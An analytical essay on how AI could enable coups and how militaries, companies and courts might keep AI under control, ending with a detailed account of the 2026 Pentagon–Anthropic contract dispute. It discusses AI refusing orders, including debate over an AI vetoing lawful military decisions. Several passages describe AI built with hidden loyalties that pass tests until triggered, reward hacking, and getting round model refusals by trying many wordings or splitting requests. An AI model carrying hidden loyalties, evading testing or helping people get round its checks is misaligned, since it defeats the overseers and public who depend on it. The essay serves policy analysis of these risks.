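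A leader can also replace people who refuse. If he can try a second person in each job, and everyone decides independently as before, his chance of success rises from 12% to 82%. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the public and Congress learned from the refusals that something was wrong, and demands for Nixon's impeachment grew.

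Soldiers' decisions to obey depend on what they expect other soldiers to do, and sometimes this works against the leader. Soldiers who expect others to refuse have less reason to risk obeying. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, commanders of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

The best-known case of one person's judgement interrupting a military system involves Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, and the satellites had mistaken sunlight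 reflected off clouds for missiles.

Petrov declined to pass on a warning that he did not believe, at a time when his superiors would have had only minutes to respond. Nobody had ordered him to fire anything, and his superiors might also have decided to wait. He later said that he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he thought that one of them would have reported an attack. If so, much depended on who was on duty that night. An AI that only forwarded the satellite data would have been worse than Petrov, but a well-designed one might have recognised the reflection sooner. His case supports having a person or an AI in the chain that can doubt what it is told.

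### How AI could remove the need for supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They rely on argument and imagined examples. No such coup has happened, and they accept that today's AI could not carry one out.

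The simplest route is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. In one hypothetical case, the army of a country in a tense standoff with a rival rushes to buy robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state, who is formally commander-in-chief, argues that the robots should obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. He later gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

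A leader could seize power with robots making up only part of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. He might have asked for obedient machines only because he wanted his orders carried out, and decided on a coup later. Once in power, he could replace striking workers with AI, and eventually the allies who helped him, so unlike present-day dictators, he would not have to keep any supporters content.

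An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, most likely to the head of an AI project. He could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation would design its successors to have the same loyalty. If the army later bought AI descended from these systems, it would pass the army's tests because it would behave normally until he signaled it to act. Buying from several suppliers would not help if they had all used the same compromised AI to design their products.

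Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. But Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. The danger would grow if AI did that work and if the project's AI were much better than anything its auditors had. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve too, and it is hard to predict whether concealment or detection will improve more.

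The last route needs no AI in the army. As training costs rise, fewer organisations can afford to develop leading AI. Managers at those that remain restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive or senior official demands an exemption, citing productivity or national security. He would then have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that nobody else can use. He could ask it to design weapons, to break into the army's existing systems, or to find weaknesses in the constitution and plan a conventional takeover. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much AI progress as three recent years. If that happened, a project a few months ahead could have abilities that its overseers did not know were possible.

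These routes reinforce each other. In a fictional example from Forethought's paper, the US government merges AI development into "Project Prometheus" in 2030 and appoints Nathan Reeves as director. He gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI that answers to him. Worried that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has every new system made secretly loyal to him, and no outside body has AI good enough to detect this. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House.

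In the story, the government owns the project, but this does not give the president control of it. If an AI has a hidden loyalty, the person who decides what it does may be a technical manager several levels down the chain of command who believes he is preventing a war. Discussions of military control usually assume that the person at the top will decide.

### Rules for a central project

Forethought would avoid a single government project unless it was needed to reduce other risks, such as theft of the AI. If a government went ahead anyway, the three would want it to:

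- form a partnership with companies instead of nationalising them, and let several organisations adapt and sell the AI;
- put the project under legislative committees and courts as well as the executive, and ideally under allied governments too;
- adopt formal rules that the AI must follow the law and not serve the political interests of a person or party;
- divide authority among the project's senior officials, for example by requiring the legislature's approval to appoint or remove them.

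The paper also proposes that no one in the armed forces should be able to command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way to ensure this is to keep human officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general who wants to use a thousand of them still has to persuade his subordinates. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together but require several people to approve their orders, with more approvals needed for bigger changes in strategy and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders.

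The number of approvers matters less than who chooses them. If five officials appointed by the president would each approve an illegal order with probability 0.9, and they decide independently, the order passes 59% of the time. If the five came from institutions he does not control, and each approved it with probability 0.5, also independently, it would pass 3% of the time. Approvals also take time, and an enemy could paralyse the army by killing the approvers or cutting their communications. An army would probably want fewer approvals for shooting down incoming missiles than for attacking a city.

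A more tentative suggestion is to bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving any domestic rebellion to human soldiers. This is attractive because soldiers could still refuse orders when a coup leader most needs them, and because the AI would have to make a narrower judgement than whether an order is constitutional. A leader could try to evade the rule by calling his opponents foreign invaders, and the rule would not stop AI from helping him with surveillance or propaganda.

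### A fictional dispute over whom the AI obeys

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a work of fiction by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues. They wrote it by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They believe something like it could happen, but the story is not evidence that it will.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI that can do most of its own research. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that the AI may be working against its makers. The government then places several officials alongside the company's managers on an Oversight Committee. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and the president shuts down the most advanced projects of five rival companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

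The committee now controls an AI that will follow human orders, but nobody has clearly decided whose orders it should follow. The document governing the AI's behaviour is vague and seems to put the company's leadership at the top. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, and others fear that a colleague will do it first. They agree that any change to the document will need the consent of the full committee, which includes the president, between four and nine other officials, and between five and ten technology executives. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly ask it for help against the others.

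The arrangement mostly holds. When the vice president runs for president in 2028, the committee has to decide whether he can use the AI, which is the world's best campaign adviser. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because a member might expose any favoritism.

In the story, logs and shared authority could keep committee members from betraying one another, but they protect people outside the committee much less. Its dozen or so members decide how much help candidates for public office will get. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Congress and the courts fail to stop an earlier stage of the project because they are too slow, divided, deferential to the president and poorly informed. They later wrote that they did not consider it desirable for the committee to have so much power. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026),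 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

The story also illustrates a problem with relying on the law. If the AI is instructed to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make the next AI secretly loyal to him, and this would probably not be illegal. A law-abiding AI might therefore help to build a successor that disregards the law.

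### Putting the law above orders

An army could train its AI to refuse illegal orders whoever gives them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a similar proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for advanced AI agents in general. They start from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An accountant, for example, has a duty to obey the law even if his client tells him to commit fraud. Without that duty, clients could profit from crimes while leaving the harm to others. Because an AI cannot be sent to prison as a human agent can, its developers would have to build in a reluctance to break the law.

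A law-following AI would need to make fewer moral judgments than the soldier of conscience Yudkowsky described in 2002, who would decide for himself whether a war was right. It could fight in an unwise war that the legislature had properly approved, but it would refuse an order to arrest legislators.

However, existing law has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, a police officer can legally watch a political meeting in a public square, but the law may not cover an AI that watches every meeting in the country. Many crimes also depend on intent, and lawyers cannot simply apply that concept to an AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence. Legislators would have to close the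 gaps before the army relied on the AI, but a leader who benefits from the gaps may prefer to leave them open.

A leader may also be able to change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers were in the building during the vote. A law-following AI would have had to decide whether the vote was valid. If it had looked only at the procedure and the result, it might have accepted Hitler's decrees as law from then on.

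### Constitutions for models

AI companies also write documents that describe how their models should behave. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that OpenAI calls its document a model spec and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The companies use these documents to guide training, for example by having an AI grade a model's answers against the document and rewarding the better ones.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those others. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The prohibition is absolute for the most extreme attempts. In other cases, Claude has to judge legitimacy by considering whether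 someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or concealed.

This covers some cases that a rule about obeying the law would miss, such as a legal takeover that removes every later check. It also gives a private company's staff a large say in what counts as legitimate. Anthropic applies the constitution to its general-purpose models but says it also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it, so the constitution may not govern a particular model the army uses.

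How well a written rule works also depends on the training. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that developers cannot rule out that a model follows its document only as a means to some other goal, or only in situations like those it met in training. In several experiments on reward hacking and insecure code, some models behaved well on standard questions but badly when the setting changed. A coup would be very different from ordinary training, so a model's good behavior on standard tests may not carry over to one.

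Someone trying to get around the rule can also ask more than once. If a model would agree to 5% of the ways a request could be worded, a person who tries 20 independent wordings has a 64% chance of finding one that works. A model that starts each conversation afresh won't remember the earlier attempts, whereas a colonel who has turned down a plot will remember it and may warn others. A plotter could also use AI advisers to write more persuasive justifications, or divide the work into requests that each look innocent, such as help with lobbying, which is legal, or with finding security holes, which defenders also need to do.

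### Logs and auditors

Forethought recommends logging how people use powerful AI and reviewing the logs for patterns, taking each user's role and duties into account. Someone in the personnel department who repeatedly asked about the parliament building's defences would stand out, even if no single question looked suspicious. The AI could also alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

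Secrecy makes review harder in a military project, because a full record of what the AI did in a war would be extremely valuable to the enemy. The paper suggests showing classified information to legislators from all major parties, and publishing edited versions where possible. The reviewers also have to be quick, because a successful coup would put the plotters in charge of the review. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

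Logs would not reveal a loyalty that someone had built into the AI before it entered service. Auditors would need to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. A project can make tampering harder by having separate teams write the rules, prepare the training data and train the model. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, store copies in several places and check whether the model still matches. These checks would detect later changes to the model, but not a loyalty that was already present when the project took the fingerprint.

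A powerful enough leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this but thinks they would still help, because removing them takes effort and attracts attention, and because a leader may never consider seizing power unless he sees an easy chance. It also argues that powerful people have a reason to agree to the safeguards in advance, since none of them can be sure who would win. This seems right for rivals with roughly equal power, but a president who already controls the leading project may have little doubt that he would win.

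### The objection from civilian control

Armed forces have a strong argument against AI that can refuse orders. In a democracy, elected politicians decide whether to fight and the armed forces carry out the decision. Generals may argue against a war in private or resign, but they may not veto it. An AI that could choose which wars to fight would have that veto. If the army depended on it, an elected government would need its permission to defend the country, and voters could not remove it.

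Armies can tolerate human refusal partly because it is limited. A soldier who refuses risks a court martial, and others can usually take his place. If 1% of 10,000 soldiers wrongly refuse a lawful order, the army loses about 100 of them for the day. But if 10,000 drones run the same AI, they share the same judgement, so a 1% chance of the AI wrongly refusing is a 1% chance that they will all stop at once. An enemy would look for ways to cause this, perhaps by forging evidence that the drones were about to attack civilians. The unelected staff of the company that trained the AI would also have influenced which wars the country could fight.

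This objection is very persuasive against an AI that judges whether a war is just. It is weaker against one that refuses clearly illegal orders, because armies already require soldiers to refuse such orders and few people consider this a threat to civilian control. An AI that would obey an order to shoot prisoners gives the politician in charge more power than the law gives him over human soldiers.

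Complete obedience can also undermine civilian control, which is meant to put the armed forces under a constitutional government that includes the legislature and the courts. If a president uses obedient AI to ignore both, a civilian still commands the forces, but the constitutional government no longer controls them.

The hardest cases are those in which the law is disputed. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without congressional approval must generally withdraw them after 60 days. In 2011, President Obama continued air operations over Libya beyond that limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed. An AI that followed the president's reading would have let him decide the limits of his own authority, while one that refused to continue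 would have ended American participation in the operation because of its own legal opinion.

Forethought considers three ways for an AI to settle such questions and finds serious problems with each. It could try to follow the intent behind the law or its instructions, but this gives great power to the people who wrote the instructions, who might have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. It could predict how a committee or a court would rule. But if a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, people would stop deferring to it, while an AI that always deferred would help the judges take over. Or it could interpret the text itself, but a clever lawyer might then find a loophole that leads it to do something everyone else considers absurd.

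The paper recommends testing the AI beforehand on a huge number of strange and disputed cases, and choosing principles that rarely fail catastrophically. Courts would still have to decide real cases as they arose. American courts have often declined to rule on whether a president may use force abroad, so an AI that waits for a ruling may not get one before the war ends.

Another option is for the AI to stand aside during a genuine constitutional crisis and leave matters to human soldiers. This works if the army still has enough of them. If AI has already replaced most of them, standing aside will favour whichever side commands the few who remain. A country that wants this option has to decide, before it automates its army, how many human soldiers to keep.

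### Chief executives

Denying the army control of AI would not remove these dangers, because a company's chief executive could use any of the same routes, and a company has fewer internal checks than a state. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but when OpenAI's board did so in 2023, it could not make the dismissal last.

Members of the *AI 2027* team later gave their personal guesses of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over. The guesses ranged from 2% to 20%, and were higher if small groups of plotters were included.

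Rules for a company's AI need to cover more than obedience to the law, because an AI that will do anything legal could help a chief executive mislead the board or build hidden loyalties into the next model. Forethought suggests that a company's AI should refuse to help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders. This protects the public only if the board and shareholders want something different from the chief executive.

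The paper describes contracts between governments and AI companies as a particularly promising way to divide authority, because they are fairly easy to arrange and could let either side veto a dangerous project or deployment. A company's veto is useful only if its managers are willing to lose the contract, and the government's only if officials can find out what the company is doing with AI that it has not sold to them.

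## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, from its contracts after the company refused to let the military use Claude for everything the law permits. Two federal courts then reached opposite results, and the case was still open in late November. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, not its owner or regulator, and the two sides disagreed about what such a customer may demand.

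The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest public account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. The government did not contest most of the facts she relied on, but it drew very different conclusions from them.

### The lawful-use clause

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.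 At the time, nobody at the Pentagon recorded these limits as a security risk.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the military use an AI for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own rules forbid it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

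On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order came in a memorandum on AI strategy, in a section about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Any exception for Anthropic would now depart from Hegseth's own rule, which presumably made it harder for Michael to grant one, even if he thought the two limits would rarely matter.

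### What the military was using

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had mostly used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. When Anthropic announced the models, it said they would refuse less often when working with classified material.

The public version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use as it happens, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the software only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts either, so it has to trust the Pentagon to follow the usage policy. If an officer had used Claude Gov to choose targets for an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it from news reports.

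Anthropic still controls the training. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each new version on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to put it into service. After that the model does not change. Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and can only offer a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's constitution applies to Claude Gov, since the company exempts some specialised models from parts of it. Lin's description of Claude Gov does not mention the constitution. This is a serious gap in public knowledge, because the constitution's refusals would matter most in a model that an army uses.

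### The ultimatum

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

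Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. According to Fortune (2026), the company complained that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company in a post of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

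Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei, whose company competed with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked. He soon apologised for the tone, and wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the message did not reflect his considered views and that even OpenAI had called the announcement of its deal confusing. If the agreement did include a working safety layer, the Pentagon accepted a technical restraint from OpenAI in the same week that it rejected two contractual restraints from Anthropic.

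Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. In it, Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

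### Powers short of ownership

Invoking the Defense Production Act was the more drastic of Hegseth's two threats. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. In March 2020 Trump used it to direct General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used another part of it to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, a use closer to ordinary regulation.

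Nobody has tested whether the act can force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon might have replied that the policy restricted the customer and had nothing to do with the sale. Even if the Pentagon had won, ordering Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov would have been much simpler than ordering it to train a new model with different values. Engineers who thought the work was wrong could have resigned, and nobody could easily have proved that those who stayed were doing their best.

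Taking over the company would have been harder still. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A section of the 1948 draft law lets a president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a defence order. But Congress wrote that section for factories, and a court would have to decide whether it also covers a trained model.

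The government used powers of exclusion rather than any of these powers of compulsion. Exclusion cannot force a developer to comply, but it can make refusal very expensive. Hegseth invoked two such powers. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from a 2010 defence bill, lets the secretary shut a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives federal agencies a similar power over their own contracts. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went beyond both, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported it.

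That ban could have done the most damage. Anthropic estimated that the measures together might cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. A smaller company with the same scruples might have signed by the 5 p.m. deadline to avoid such losses.

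Lin, like Amodei, thought the two threats contradicted each other, since Anthropic could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. They are not quite contradictory, because an army that depends heavily on a supplier can worry for that very reason about what the supplier might do. But if the Pentagon had really feared sabotage, it would not have wanted to use Anthropic's product for six more months, or have been trying to close a deal with the company on the day Anthropic received the letter.

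### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon's case is mainly about democracy. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to the uncertainty that results when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

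Some of this is persuasive. According to Michael, Anthropic's negotiators said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could telephone the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic meant this as a concession, since it loosened the limit. But to an officer facing incoming missiles, having to call would give a veto to someone neither elected nor trained to make the decision. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's repeated statements that Anthropic wanted no part in operational decisions.

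The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. It is a much weaker reason to stop the Department of Veterans Affairs from using Claude. The argument also treats the executive branch as the whole elected government. Under a lawful-use clause, the administration's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, and they may do so in secret. A president can also choose a disputed reading of the law, as Obama did over Libya. Congress could settle the matter by writing Anthropic's two limits into law or by forbidding suppliers to impose them. Either law would have a stronger democratic mandate than a memorandum or a usage policy.

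Anthropic had a different argument for each limit. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, but the Pentagon ran its own tests, and armed forces have long experience of deciding when an imperfect weapon is good enough. A model that identifies targets correctly 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Whether that is unacceptable depends partly on how many mistakes soldiers would make in the same conditions. Lin's account of the negotiations contains no such figures from either side.

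The reliability argument will also stop supporting Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons if models improve enough. The company would then have to agree to the weapons or find another reason to refuse. The obvious one is that an obedient machine will carry out illegal orders that soldiers can refuse. Amodei came close to this argument when he wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day.

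His argument about surveillance, by contrast, gets stronger as AI improves. He told Michael that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies, for example, have bought records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst can use these records to follow a few suspects, but a capable AI could combine them with other data to profile everyone in them, and each step might be legal.

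The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. It may have refused them on principle, to keep other suppliers from setting rules too. Or the two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", since analysing purchased data could be legal and still be what worried Amodei. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A defence secretary can also rewrite it, so the policy Parnell described could change during the contract.

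It is still somewhat uncomfortable for a company to fill gaps in the law through its terms of service. Many people who like Anthropic's two limits would be unhappy if another supplier refused to let its AI help enforce civil rights law. The usual protection is that the customer can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon could in February 2026. That protection would disappear if one company got far ahead of the rest.

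### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under FASCSA. The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

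On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a fair hearing and misused § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Michael's memorandum had relied on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, but the government could not show how. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it, and that many other software suppliers could also hide something in an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and argued in public.

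The Pentagon's fallback argument is a little stronger than she allowed. Standard tests can miss behaviour tied to a narrow trigger, as they did in the insecure-code experiments, so a determined developer might be able to hide a refusal that appeared only in a certain kind of war. But this is true of every developer, including those the Pentagon chose instead, and the lawful-use clause would not prevent it. The government's own lawyers wrote that the risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department), so Anthropic could not have removed it by signing.

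In Washington, two of the three judges took the danger more seriously. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw "a spectacular overreach by the government". On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the designation under FASCSA. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for it.

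The two laws define the risk differently. FASCSA refers to what "any person" might do, and the majority concluded that it does not require bad intent. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* summarizes it, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Henderson thought FASCSA, too, required malice, and found none.

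Lin had found little significance in what seem to be the same two episodes. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian body using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The objection to an operation was a remark by an unnamed executive to another software company, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object. These facts hardly prove a plan to commit sabotage, but they are better evidence that a model or its makers might hesitate at a bad moment, and that was enough under the majority's reading of FASCSA.

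The two courts disagree on free speech. Lin pointed out that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and that Trump and Hegseth filled their posts with complaints about the company's attitude and ideology. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the designation was a response to the rejected contract term. The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, since Hegseth had named both the clause and the penalty two days before Amodei's statement. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for raising its risk level.

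Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under § 3252 and related measures by other agencies, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under FASCSA alone. It had set 30 September as the date to end all its dealings with the company. Contractors have to remove Claude from military work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept, because the ruling lets the Pentagon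 treat a domestic supplier's product restrictions as a security risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by the start of December.

The government continued to deal with Anthropic in the meantime. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled.

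### A tool that argues

In 2002 Yudkowsky feared that commanders would want a tool and would treat an AI's refusal as a fault to repair. Hegseth's statement in January 2026 that the Pentagon would not use "AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" gives that fear some support. The appeals court's ruling gives it stronger support. If a model's trained reluctance can count as a supply chain risk, a company that wants military contracts has a reason to train the reluctance out even if no general orders it to.

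But the refusal was Anthropic's, and Claude had little to do with it. The Pentagon demanded a change to a contract, and Lin's order records no demand to retrain the model. Claude's own clearest refusals were at the disease agency, and Anthropic got rid of them, as Yudkowsky expected an ordinary software company to do. It was probably right to, since the researchers seem to have had legitimate questions. Still, no one on either side appears to have wondered whether Claude had noticed something they had missed, and Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet a good enough tool.

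Anthropic's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier resembled the refund that Yudkowsky had imagined for the cigarette advertiser. The Pentagon accepted the help but punished the company anyway, which suggests that an important enough customer may not let a developer withdraw without punishment. Anthropic also used something like the contractual veto that Forethought had proposed. The veto kept Claude out of two kinds of work for as long as the Pentagon honoured the contract, but it did not limit what the Pentagon could do with other developers' models.

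The dispute offers no evidence about Yudkowsky's deeper worry, that military work would stop a young AI from developing morally. Claude Gov does not change once it is in service, so the Pentagon's requests could not damage it morally, and it could not learn to correct its makers. The dispute was also less dangerous because Claude was replaceable. Hegseth could threaten to do without it because other companies sold similar products. If there were only one superintelligence in the world, a defence secretary could not make that threat, and would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for greater powers.
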